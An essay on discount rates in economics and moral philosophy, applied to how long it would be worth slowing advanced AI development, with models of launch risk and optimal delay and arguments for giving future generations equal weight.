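# Discounting future generations and the case for slowing AI

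## What discounting means and what slowing AI would trade

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's weight in a decision falls for each year it is delayed. Governments use discount rates to compare a cost this year with a benefit decades from now, such as when they decide how fast to cut carbon emissions. The same calculation applies to whether the companies and states developing advanced artificial intelligence should slow down. Much of the loss from a slowdown would fall within a few years on people already alive, while much of the possible gain would go to people not yet born. The weight given to those future people therefore strongly affects whether a slowdown is worthwhile and how long it should last.

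### What a slowdown gives up and what it might gain

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described both sides of the trade in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, each year of delay would mean that people die of diseases that could soon have been cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slower growth would also make people wait longer for higher incomes.

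On the other side, a delay could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, but only if people use the time to do so. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. This is the judgement of one company's head, not a measurement, and "seriously wrong" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a September 2026 column in The Irish Times, argues that rogue AI agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough to justify caution, even without extinction. Such harms would come soon and affect people now living, so discounting barely reduces their weight. Discounting matters most for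 the part of the benefit of slowing AI that comes from humanity having a long future.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. A slowdown lowers the pace of development, whereas a pause halts frontier development or deployment for a limited time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a slowdown but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

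### Discounting money and discounting welfare

*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the economic and philosophical literature, defines the discount factor for a future date as the most consumption a society should be willing to give up today to have one more unit of consumption at that date. Consumption here covers the goods and services that people use, including some without a market price, such as clean air. If a society should be willing to give up at most 61 pence of consumption today for one more pound's worth in ten years, the discount factor for that date is 0.61. This corresponds to a consumption discount rate, R, of 5% a year.

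Two quite different things can make the later pound count for less. People may be richer by then, so that an extra pound does less for them. Or the society may care less about welfare, about how well people's lives actually go, merely because it comes later. The yearly rate of this second kind of discounting is pure time preference, ρ. Economists combine the two in Ramsey's formula:

R = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η, the curvature of utility, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the welfare from one more pound falls by roughly η%. The formula is named after Frank Ramsey. Many economists regard his 1928 paper on saving as the origin of the approach, although the formula does not appear there, as Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of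 a Pure Time Preference*.

If ρ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, then R = 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. At 2% growth, consumption per person doubles in about 35 years. With η = 2, this doubling cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter. Pure time preference of 1% a year over the same 35 years multiplies that by about 0.71, which leaves just under 0.18, about the same as discounting a pound at 5% for 35 years. Most of the discount in this example comes from expected growth, so a person who gave future welfare the same weight as present welfare (ρ = 0) would still discount future money at 4%.

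The British government's rate has the same structure. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance for judging public projects, adds pure time preference of 0.5%, catastrophic risk of 1% and a wealth effect of 1 × 2%, for a total of 3.5% in the first 30 years. The Treasury uses ρ for the sum of the first two, 1.5%, so its "time preference" is three times its pure time preference.

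The Treasury leaves out the wealth effect for health and life and discounts them at 1.5%, because rising incomes reduce the welfare gained from an extra pound but not from an extra year of life. A benefit worth £1 million in 30 years is valued today at about £356,000 if it consists of goods and about £640,000 if it consists of better health.

The distinction still applies when we put a price on life. In the example above, an extra pound 35 years from now brings a quarter of the welfare that it brings today, so welfare worth one pound today will be worth four pounds then. Discounting those four pounds at 5% leaves about 0.71 of a pound, the same result as discounting the welfare directly at 1%. The growth in the money value of welfare cancels the ηg part of the rate, leaving only ρ.

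Most of what is at stake in slowing AI is welfare in this sense: years of life that earlier cures would add, deaths in a catastrophe, and the lives of later generations. These should be discounted at ρ, plus any allowance for the chance that they never come about. Applying the 5% rate for money to lives a century away would give them less than a hundredth of the weight of present lives, while a 1% rate would give them more than a third.

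The ηg term does apply to the extra goods that faster growth would bring, but a discount rate on consumption is a tool for valuing small additions to a future whose growth is already given, and rapid progress in AI could change g itself. If consumption grew by 10% a year instead of 2%, the formula with ρ = 1% and η = 2 would give R = 21%, which means that one more pound would matter little to people who had become so rich. R does not measure how good it would be for them to become rich. That requires comparing the whole of one future with the whole of another. The standard method, in Greaves's account, is to work out the welfare that a person gets from consumption at each date, multiply by the number of people alive, apply the weight for the date, and add up over time. Only ρ discounts welfare, while η is used earlier, to convert consumption into welfare.

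### How the weights compound

Under exponential discounting the weight falls by the same proportion every year. Welfare t years from now gets the weight

1 / (1 + ρ)^t

or, in models that treat time as continuous, e^(−ρt), which is nearly the same number when the rate is low. A constant proportion has one convenient property. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a plan that looks best today will still look best next year if nothing else has changed. Hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply at first and slowly later, lacks this property.

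The table shows the weight that remains at three yearly discount rates. The 5% column is included for comparison and uses the rate for money from the example.

| Years from now | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.00000000003 |
| 1,500 | 0.22 | 0.0000003 | practically zero |

The choice between a discount rate of 0.1% and one of 1% makes little difference over a decade but a very large one over 1,500 years. At 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for about a third as much as the welfare of one person today. At 0.1%, their welfare counts for as much as that of more than 220,000 people today.

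Suppose humanity lasts forever, with a constant population living equally good lives. Without discounting, its total future welfare is infinite. With a constant discount rate ρ, the discounted total is 1/ρ years of present welfare, which is 100 years at 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. At 1%, half of the total falls within the next 70 years. On these simple assumptions, cutting the chance of immediate extinction by one percentage point is worth about one year of the whole world's present welfare at ρ = 1%, and about ten years at ρ = 0.1%.

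### Four reasons for giving later benefits less weight

People may want to discount the future for any of four reasons, which do not all justify the same kind of discount.

Pure time preference gives welfare less weight solely because it comes later. If two people have equally good lives, one now and one in 200 years, it gives the later life less weight even if that life is certain to occur. Many moral philosophers think that ρ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive rate, but they also call it absurd to hold that present welfare is simply better than future welfare. They argue instead that people stand in a particular relation to their own time, which gives them grounds for unequal concern, much as a parent may care more for their own child without thinking that the child's welfare is worth more than a stranger's.

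The ηg term discounts future consumption because people are expected to be richer, so that discount disappears if they are not. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the formula with ρ = 1% and η = 2 would give R = −1%, and an extra pound for our poorer descendants would count for more than a pound today. The term uses time only as a proxy for growth, and Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that time is a poor proxy over the long horizons of climate policy. The same worry applies at least as much to AI, which might either multiply growth or end it. Some egalitarians would go further than Ramsey's formula and give less weight to the welfare of people who will be better off, as well as to their extra pounds. Beard and Kaczmarek favour a version of this. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some future people may be no better off than we are, and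 that it would be wrong to discount their welfare because they live at the same time as people who are better off.

There may also be nobody alive to benefit. If civilisation has a yearly probability h of ending, its chance of surviving shrinks exponentially over time, and the expected value of future welfare shrinks with it. In a calculation, h is added to ρ, so the two are often combined into a single number. But h is a matter of fact rather than of how much one cares, so someone who gives all generations equal weight should still take it into account. Estimates differ widely. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year. The Treasury allows 1% for catastrophic risk, though this also covers lesser disruptions such as natural disasters, and a small premium because a project's benefits tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. If the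 full 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the century.

The discount rate should include only the background hazard, which is the danger from causes other than the decision being made. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, hold that a risk created by our own action must be counted against that action, measured by all the welfare that would be lost. This matters for AI because a delay is meant to reduce the launch risk p, the probability that launching an advanced system causes an existential catastrophe. Putting p into the discount rate would treat the danger as a reason to care less about the people it threatens.

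The last reason for discounting is that most people accept special duties to their children, friends and fellow citizens, and these ties weaken over time. This justifies little discounting by a single individual, since strangers are unrelated to that person whichever century they live in. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies that the present generation as a whole is more closely related to the next generation, its own children, than to later ones. On this view, the weight given to each generation depends on distance in the family tree rather than distance in time. The weights would drop from one generation to the next, but not necessarily by a steady percentage each year.

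All four reasons make weight depend on something that changes more or less smoothly as the date gets further away. The form of person-affecting view that matters here instead has a sharp cutoff, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose one child is five today and another will be born in ten years. In eighty years, the first will be 85 and the second 70. Discounting at ρ = 1% gives their welfare in that year the same weight, about 0.45. The person-affecting view gives full weight to the first person's welfare and none to the second's. Raising the discount rate cannot reproduce this view, because a high rate would also give almost no weight to the old age of today's children.

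As Greaves points out, the ordinary framework for discounting takes the size of the future population as given, so it doesn't address whether it is good for additional people to exist. Building a new road has little effect on how many people will ever live, but an existential catastrophe could prevent billions of people from being born. Counting their absence as a loss, with or without a discount, requires a view on whether their existence would be good.

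## How the discount rate sets the length of a worthwhile delay

A simple model can show how the discount rate affects the choice between launching advanced AI now, later or never. It treats the launch as a single event that causes an existential catastrophe with probability p, the launch risk. After a catastrophe, nothing more of value happens. Otherwise, life is better from then on. Nobody has measured the launch risk or how fast safety research lowers it, so the model is an illustration, not a forecast. It can still show when people who disagree about discounting must also disagree about AI, and when they need not.

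### Launching now or never

Suppose that waiting is impossible, so that people must either launch today or give up the technology for good. Suppose too that a successful launch makes every future year k times as good as it would otherwise have been. Without AI, a steady future is worth 1/ρ years of present welfare. With a successful launch it is worth k/ρ, so launching is better than never launching when

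(1 − p) × k/ρ > 1/ρ

The 1/ρ appears on both sides and cancels, so the risk cutoff is p* = 1 − 1/k whatever the discount rate. If AI would make life a quarter better, k is 1.25 and the cutoff is 20%. At ρ = 1%, a launch at that risk exchanges a future worth 100 years of present welfare for an 80% chance of one worth 125. At ρ = 0.1%, it exchanges 1,000 years for an 80% chance of 1,250. In both cases, launching and not launching have equal expected value. Because k multiplies welfare, doubling everyone's income would not usually make k equal to 2.

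In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built a model in which the discount rate drops out in this way, because all the growth and all the danger from AI arrive at the start. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) that the result is much more general. The discount rate, the population, the quality of life and the danger of extinction from other causes may all change over time. Each of these multiplies the welfare at a given date before the dates are added up, so multiplying welfare by k at every date multiplies the total by k, however the other factors change. If V is the value of the future without AI, a launch with extinction risk p is worth (1 − p)kV, and V cancels when we compare the two.

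Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year and someone who gives all generations equal weight could accept the same launch risk, because each would use their own weights for both what humanity might gain and what it might lose.

This agreement holds only if the launch improves every future year by the same factor and leaves population size and later extinction risk unchanged. AI might not meet these conditions. Suppose AI left the quality of life unchanged but ended a background extinction risk, h, of 0.1% a year. The future would be worth 1/(ρ + h) without AI and 1/ρ with it, which gives a cutoff of h/(ρ + h). That is 50% at ρ = 0.1%, 9% at ρ = 1% and 2% at ρ = 5%. The discount rate matters again because the benefit is extra years far in the future, while the risk comes today. It also matters if AI speeds up growth, because the benefits then start small and increase over time.

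Even when the discount rate cancels out, the highest acceptable risk of extinction can be alarming. If AI made life ten times better, it would be 90%. Ord replies that taking a large risk can be better than going without AI and still be a bad choice if there is a safer way to get it. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a shop nearby sells one for a dollar. Most people who worry about existential risk from AI want humanity to develop it more slowly and carefully, not to give it up, and Ord accepts that the value of doing this depends on the discount rate.

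### What a year of delay costs

Let V now stand for the value of a successful future with AI, counted from the day of the launch. Launching today is worth (1 − p)V. Launching τ years from now, when the risk has fallen to p′, is worth

e^(−ρτ) × (1 − p′)V

provided that life during the wait is worth so little beside V that it can be ignored. When the delay is short compared with 1/ρ, discounting takes away a share of about ρτ. The delay therefore pays if it cuts the launch risk by more than about ρτ. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting in return for one percentage point less risk.

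| Pure time preference (ρ) | Delay that one percentage point buys |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months |
| 1% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 0.0000001% (one in a billion) | 10 million years |

The last figure is close to the delay that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 for someone who does not discount.

These figures are accurate enough when the launch risk is low. When the risk is high, they are slightly too short, because the delay postpones a future that might never have arrived anyway. At ρ = 1%, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a delay of about 1.24 years rather than one year.

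The chance that civilisation ends during the wait also shortens the worthwhile delay. If ρ is the rate of pure time preference and h is the annual probability of such a catastrophe, the loss from a delay of τ years rises from ρτ to (ρ + h)τ. If h is 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk from AI justifies a delay of at most about ten years, even for someone with no pure time preference. Someone who cares equally about all generations would therefore accept a delay of millions of years only if they also believed that humanity would be very safe in the meantime.

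Without discounting or background hazard, the loss from a delay depends on what ends humanity. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve, which a delay shifts to the right. If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, a year's delay adds a year at today's level of value and removes one at the final level, so the loss is the difference between the two. But if humanity will end through something it does itself, such as inventing a deadly technology, the delay may postpone that too. Then nothing is lost at the far end, and people gain a year at today's level. The loss does not grow with the length of the future in either case, but the value of preventing extinction does, which is why the loss from a long delay can seem small by comparison to people who do not discount.

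Ignoring life during the wait makes delay look more expensive than it is. People who wait a year for AI still live through that year. If a year without AI is worth 1/k of a year with it, the risk reduction that a short delay must achieve falls from about ρτ to

ρτ × (1 − p − 1/k)

At ρ = 1% and a low launch risk, cutting that risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of one year if life with AI would be incomparably better, about two years if it would be twice as good, and about ten years if it would be only a ninth better. The risk reduction needed to justify each year of delay falls to zero when the launch risk p equals 1 − 1/k, where life with AI would be k times as good as life without it. This is also the cutoff for choosing between launching now and never launching. At that risk, people gain nothing by launching today rather than giving up AI, so they lose nothing by waiting to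 see whether it can be made safer.

### The best launch date

So far the fall in risk has been a given amount. In practice it depends on how long people wait, so the next step is to let the risk decline steadily. If the launch risk is p0 today and safety research lowers it at the continuous rate s, the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−st). As a share of V, the expected value of planning to launch after t years is

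e^(−(h + ρ)t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−st))

The left-hand factor combines the chance that civilisation survives until the launch with the discount for the delay. The right-hand factor is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting makes the left-hand factor smaller and the right-hand one larger.

A little more waiting is worthwhile as long as s × p is greater than (h + ρ) × (1 − p). The product s × p is the speed at which the launch risk falls, and (h + ρ) × (1 − p) is the speed at which hazard and discounting eat into the value of a successful launch. Setting the two equal gives the risk cutoff, and from it the best length of wait:

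p* = (h + ρ) / (h + ρ + s)

t* = ln(p0 / p*) / s

If today's risk is at or below the cutoff, the best delay is zero. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) derived a cutoff of this form from the standpoint of people now alive, using an individual's yearly chance of dying instead of h.

In the table, the launch risk is 20% today and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The table compares fast safety progress, which removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year (s = 0.223), with slow progress, which removes 5% (s = 0.051).

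| ρ | Cutoff, fast progress | Best wait, fast progress | Cutoff, slow progress | Best wait, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 17 years | 1.9% | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 14 years | 3.8% | 33 years |
| 1% | 4.7% | 6.5 years | 17.7% | 2.4 years |
| 3% | 12.2% | 2.2 years | 37.7% | none |
| 5% | 18.6% | 0.3 years | 49.9% | none |

Today's risk does not appear in the formula for the cutoff. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now could therefore agree on how safe it must become and disagree only on how long that will take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe for the main scenario, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Starting from a 50% risk instead of 20% adds about four years to every wait under fast progress. Starting from a 5% risk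 leaves a wait of about 11 years at ρ = 0, three months at ρ = 1%, and none at ρ = 3% or above.

Because only the sum of h and ρ matters here, someone who gives all generations equal weight but thinks civilisation has a 1% chance of ending each year would wait as long as someone who discounts at 1% and sees no background hazard. The top row of the table therefore depends heavily on h. Raising h from 0.1% to 1% would cut the best wait at ρ = 0 from 17 years to 7 under fast progress, and from 46 years to 4 under slow progress. If both h and ρ were zero, there would be no best date, because each further year of safety work would lower the risk a little more and waiting would lose nothing.

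The table also assumes that a year of present life is worth almost nothing compared with a year with AI. If life with AI were only twice as good, and AI did not change the background hazard, every cutoff would be half as high. This would add about three years to each wait under fast progress. The effect would be much larger under slow progress, where the best wait at ρ = 1% would rise from 2.4 years to 16. A person's view of how much better AI could make life can therefore matter as much as the discount rate.

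Whether a higher discount rate favours delay or haste depends on how much AI would improve life. Bostrom found that discounting favours a later launch if AI would only make lives longer, because most of the added years are far away, whereas the danger is near. If AI would also make life much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people do not want to wait for the improvement. The same reversal occurs for humanity as a whole. If AI did nothing except remove the 0.1% background hazard, raising ρ from zero to 5% would lengthen the best wait under fast progress from 17 years to 18. But if AI also raised yearly welfare by as little as 0.5%, or 2% under slow progress, a higher discount rate would shorten the best wait.

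### Why the rate matters most when safety progress is slow

Raising ρ from 0 to 1% shortens the best wait by about ten years when safety progress is fast and by more than 43 years when it is slow. In both cases, the change raises the cutoff for acceptable risk at launch roughly tenfold. The wait shortens by different amounts because safety research takes about 10 years to cut the risk to a tenth if it removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, and about 45 years if it removes 5%.

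At higher discount rates, slow progress in safety research can mean that no delay is worthwhile. If the launch risk starts at 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if s is more than four times h + ρ. Safety research must then remove at least 0.4% of the remaining risk each year with no pure time preference, 4.3% at ρ = 1%, 11.7% at 3%, and 18.5% at 5%. So a person who discounts at 3% and one who does not discount at all could agree on every fact about AI, including that safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, yet the first would launch today and the second would wait until the 2070s.

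If safety research progresses slowly, the person who does not discount would lose about 15% of the expected value of their preferred plan by launching at once, and the person who discounts would lose about 70% of theirs by waiting 46 years. Even with the fairest compromise, a wait of about five years, each would lose around 10%. If research progresses quickly, each would lose only about 4% by waiting six years. Faster safety research would therefore bring the two sides closer together as well as make the launch safer.

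The discount rate matters even less when progress is very fast. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 64% a year. Gan fitted this number to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it is not a measurement. If launch risk started at 20% and fell at that speed, the best wait would be 5.2 years at ρ = 0 and 1.4 years at ρ = 5%. The difference of almost four years would still matter to people who are ill today, but it is much smaller than a gap of 46 years.

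Bostrom observed that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because the work is either soon done or too slow to be worth waiting for. With a starting risk of 20% and ρ = 1%, the best wait is 1.6 years if 90% of the remaining risk disappears each year, 6.5 years if 20% does, 7.1 years if 10% does, 2.4 years if 5% does, and zero if only 4% does. News that safety research is going badly could therefore be a reason to wait longer or to stop waiting, depending on how badly it is going and on the discount rate.

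### What the model leaves out

In the model, everyone has one constant discount rate and knows what it is. A person who discounts hyperbolically might plan to launch in five years but prefer to wait again when the date arrives. People may also be unsure which rate is right, or how likely civilisation is to survive, and an average cannot safely replace that uncertainty. The model includes people who do not yet exist. Counting only people now alive means replacing the background hazard with an individual's much higher chance of dying in a given year, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

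The model treats benefits just as simply. It assumes that a successful future has the same value V whenever it begins, and that life without AI does not improve in the meantime. If incomes would grow anyway, people give up less by waiting. The size of this reduction depends on the curvature of utility, η, which is included in k rather than modeled separately.

The model assumes that the passage of time alone reduces risk at a steady rate. But people may not use the time well, and a pause may not end when its planners intend. Safety progress may also come in bursts. Bostrom expects it to be fastest soon after developers have a complete system to study but before they release it widely, so a short pause at that point could be worth more than a longer one earlier. He also points out that developers can test a system to learn how dangerous it is. They should therefore decide which test results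 would justify a launch and which would justify more work, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

The constant background hazard may be the least realistic assumption, because waiting while a powerful AI system is in operation is more dangerous than waiting while a weak one is. Gan separates the danger of operating the current model, which grows with every month of waiting, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which does not depend on speed. The resulting rule has the same form as the one above, but without a discount rate. An extra month is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it adds removes more future hazard than people face while they wait. In Gan's scenario, the most capable AI systems arrive after 18 months at full speed. At the start, a month of waiting carries a catastrophe risk of about 0.2%. By the end, the danger from the current model alone would make a catastrophe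 about 45% likely within a month. A short pause with the usual level of safety research lowers the total risk if it comes before month 15.9 and raises it if it comes later.

Finally, the model assumes that a single decision-maker controls the launch date. A company whose rivals would launch anyway does not have that control. If it waits a year, a rival may launch first and the danger may arrive no later. In that case, the relevant risk is the risk from the rival's launch.

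## The case for giving future generations equal weight

In the model above, the person who would wait 46 years to launch AI and the person who would launch at once disagree only on the moral question of whether a year of someone's life matters less because it comes later. In *Discounting the Future*, the philosopher Broome (1994) reports that most philosophers oppose discounting welfare in this way, and he expects that many economists would agree with them.

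The view has a long history among utilitarians, who hold that everyone's happiness counts equally. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) wrote that from a universal point of view "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He made an exception only for uncertainty, since we know less about how our actions will affect people in the distant future, or whether those people will exist.

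The economist Arthur Pigou argued that people discount the future because they mistakenly see later pleasures as smaller than nearer ones of the same size. He wanted the state to correct for this, as "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. He still worked out how a positive rate would change the amount a nation should save, so an economist who includes ρ in a formula does not necessarily approve of it.

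### Why a date should not matter

Suppose a treatment can spare one person a year of severe pain, and we must choose between someone living in 2030 and someone living in 2230. The pain would be equally bad, the treatment is equally certain to work, and the two people are equally well off and equally unrelated to us. Only the date is left to justify giving the first person priority, and a date is a position in time, much as an address is a position in space. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, later reworked as an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit points out that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our actions at a rate of n percent per yard. When we give less weight to people who live far away, we do so because they are often less closely tied to us, not because of the distance itself.

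If this argument works, it rules out giving any weight to dates as such, whether the weight falls by a constant percentage or in some other way. The argument is strongest when the question is which outcome is better from no one's point of view in particular. Broome accepts Sidgwick's claim as indisputable from that standpoint, but asks whether a generation must adopt it when it acts. People now alive might claim a right to favour their own time, as parents favour their own children. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree so widely on a zero rate because they have neglected reasons of this kind. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, made the same complaint about the Stern Review, the best-known official study to use a rate near zero. Showing that dates do not matter in themselves does not refute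 this defence, because it relies on a relation between people that happens to weaken with time.

Ramsey once wrote as though he took the partial view. In a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote from a volume published after his death, he describes a picture of the world drawn in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as coins. He applied the same perspective to time. The world will one day cool and everything will die, but "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek infer that Ramsey's famous sentence of 1928 may have repeated Pigou's orthodoxy rather than expressed his own opinion. That is possible, but the two passages don't have to conflict. The distant future could look small to Ramsey personally without his believing that a nation should discount it when deciding how much to save.

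Broome tested the idea that welfare is worth less just because it comes later by applying it to the past. If the value of welfare falls by 1% a year, the welfare of someone who lived 400 years ago was worth 53 times as much as ours. We can rarely benefit people who are long dead, but Shakespeare seems to have thought that lasting fame was a great benefit to a writer, and we can still add to his. On this view, spreading Shakespeare's fame would be far more important than almost anything we could do for ourselves, which few people would accept. Defenders of discounting could avoid this conclusion by saying that each generation should give its own welfare the most weight and discount both past and future welfare. But then different generations would have different standards for what is best, and discounting would again be a form of partiality towards one's own time.

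The philosopher John Rawls thought that fairness ruled out time preference. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belonged to. The present has no more reason to discount the future than the future has to discount the present, so he thought these people would reject both. Broome replied that they might accept a constant discount rate. Each generation would then count for a little less than the one before it and a little more than the one after it, so every generation would be in the same position relative to its neighbours. Rawls's argument is therefore weakest against the constant rates that economists use.

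Broome and the economist Tyler Cowen each gave an argument that does apply to constant rates. Suppose a clinic can implant a frozen embryo either now or in 70 years. The child's life will be equally good either way, and the choice affects nobody else. If the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are, the two outcomes are equally good. But anyone who discounts at ρ = 1% must say that the life adds about twice as much value if it starts now. Any other weight that falls over time also makes the earlier life count for more, though not necessarily by a factor of two.

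Cowen based his version on people's preferences, reasoning that if everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good. This raises the odd question of what someone prefers before they exist. Broome avoided that question by referring only to welfare, but he could not decide how much the argument proves. A committed discounter can keep their view by replying that it really is better for a good life to come sooner, though they must then give up the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are.

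### What a constant rate does over centuries

A second kind of argument is to assume a constant discount rate and work out what follows. Suppose we are certain that a policy would save one life today and cause deaths in 500 years. At a yearly rate ρ, one death today counts for as much as (1 + ρ)^500 deaths then. At 1% this is 1.01^500, or about 145 deaths. At 5% it is 1.05^500, or about 39 billion, nearly five times the number of people now alive.

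| ρ | Deaths in 500 years that count as much as one today | Years until one death today counts as much as a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 13,800 |
| 1% | 145 | 1,390 |
| 5% | 39 billion | 283 |

Discounting can make even a small benefit today outweigh many future deaths. If each death 500 years from now deprives the victim of 50 years of life, a 5% annual discount rate makes one pleasant hour for one person today outweigh about 90,000 such deaths. At 1%, one of those deaths still matters no more than the loss of about four months of life today.

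Parfit used deaths from escaped radiation as his example, writing that at a discount rate of 5% a year, a single death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 285 million, and reaching a billion takes about 425 years, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Cowen and Parfit made the same point from the victim's perspective by asking readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. Cleopatra died more than 2,000 years ago. If the extra helping was worth as much to her as five minutes of life, and each person who dies today loses 50 years, then at a discount rate of 1% a year her dessert would outweigh more than 100 of these deaths. The example is effective because it puts the reader in the position of the victim. Someone who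 would object to this trade when they are the victim has a reason not to impose it on others.

Few economists would discount welfare at 5%, a rate more typical for money, so the 1% figures are a fairer test of what people propose. Lowering the rate further only postpones the date by which one death outweighs a million, so the objection applies to every constant rate above zero. Someone committed to discounting could accept this result and say that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. That reply seems weaker at 1% over 500 years, since most people can understand a choice between one death and 145.

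The large numbers are an objection to only some ways of discounting future welfare, however. Suppose the weight of future welfare fell by 1% a year until it reached one half, after about 70 years, and then stayed there. One death today would count for as much as two deaths at any date after that, whether in 500 years or 50,000. A weight that never stops falling can also avoid the worst results if it falls slowly enough. With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + 0.01t), where t is the number of years from now, one death today counts for as much as six deaths in 500 years, or about a million deaths in 100 million years. Parfit thought that if we may favour closer relatives, this favouritism should level off. He saw no reason to care more about the fifteenth generation after ours than about the sixteenth.

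These gentler weights have a drawback, which Ramsey explained when he insisted that any discount rate should be constant. Suppose people in 1928 apply a high rate to the first fifty years and a low rate after that. They will use the low rate to compare welfare in 2000 with welfare in 2050. People alive in 2000 will use the high rate for the same comparison, because those are their first fifty years. They may then undo what the earlier generation planned, even though only the date has changed. Ramsey's own example of a constant rate was about three-quarters of a percent a year, which halves the weight of welfare roughly every century.

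Discounting the welfare of later generations at a constant rate keeps plans consistent, but eventually lets trivial benefits now outweigh mass death in the far future. A rate that falls over time can avoid this, but later generations may then want to overturn the plans of earlier ones. If weights depend only on how far away a date is, equal weight is the only option that avoids both problems without making later people count for more than we do. This advantage may not persuade someone who would accept a few reversed plans in order to favour people now alive.

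### Counting risk and wealth directly

Many people who discount the future use the discount rate as a convenient substitute for other factors that matter, not because they think time matters in itself. Parfit went through the usual factors and objected that a discount rate misrepresents them, by presenting a less likely harm as if it were less bad. He also objected that it gives wrong answers whenever the factor it stands in for does not grow at a steady percentage each year.

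When a future harm might not happen, it is better to estimate how likely the deaths are at each date, and count every expected death in full, than to apply a yearly discount rate. For example, radiation that escapes in the far future might kill fewer people because somebody will have found a remedy. Suppose researchers have an even chance of finding one within a century and no chance after that. Deaths from radiation are then half as likely at any date more than a century away. A yearly discount rate of 0.7% matches this after 100 years, when it gives a weight of about one half. After 500 years it gives a weight of only 3%, although the deaths are still half as likely, so it understates the danger about sixteenfold.

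Ramsey noticed a related problem with wars and earthquakes. He argued that assuming a very low interest rate on savings does not fully account for these disasters, because they destroy the savings themselves as well as the interest, and can make the true return negative.

A second reason for discounting, that early benefits can be invested, applies to money but not to everything people value. A pound this year is worth more than a pound in twenty years because it can earn a return in the meantime. But if a new airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year. Nobody could have invested next year's enjoyment to produce more later, so the loss in twenty years is no smaller than the loss next year.

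Parfit also considered a policy that might cause birth defects, for which a government would pay compensation. If savings earn 5% a year, paying £100,000 in twenty years requires setting aside only about £38,000 now. Later defects are cheaper to compensate, but they are no less bad for the people who have them. The saving also disappears if the government will never pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which defects the policy caused, but an official who had already built the saving into the discount rate might not notice.

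We can likewise estimate how rich the people affected will be and value an extra pound less the richer they are, without changing the weight we give their welfare.

Some economists defend discounting on the grounds that a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences, including their impatience. Parfit distinguished whether a government may overrule voters who care little about the distant future from whether those voters are right. Majority support would not make an unjust war just, even if we thought that the government should obey the majority. Interest rates don't show whether the voters are right either, because, as Broome pointed out, they reflect the choices of adults who now save and borrow. Those adults may care about their descendants, but children and people not yet born, who will receive most of the benefits of a very long-term policy, have no say in the market.

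Parfit gave a similar reply to the objections that equal weight would demand too much sacrifice and that we owe more to those closest to us. He argued that if we accept a limit on sacrifice or a duty to our own children, we should state that limit or duty directly.

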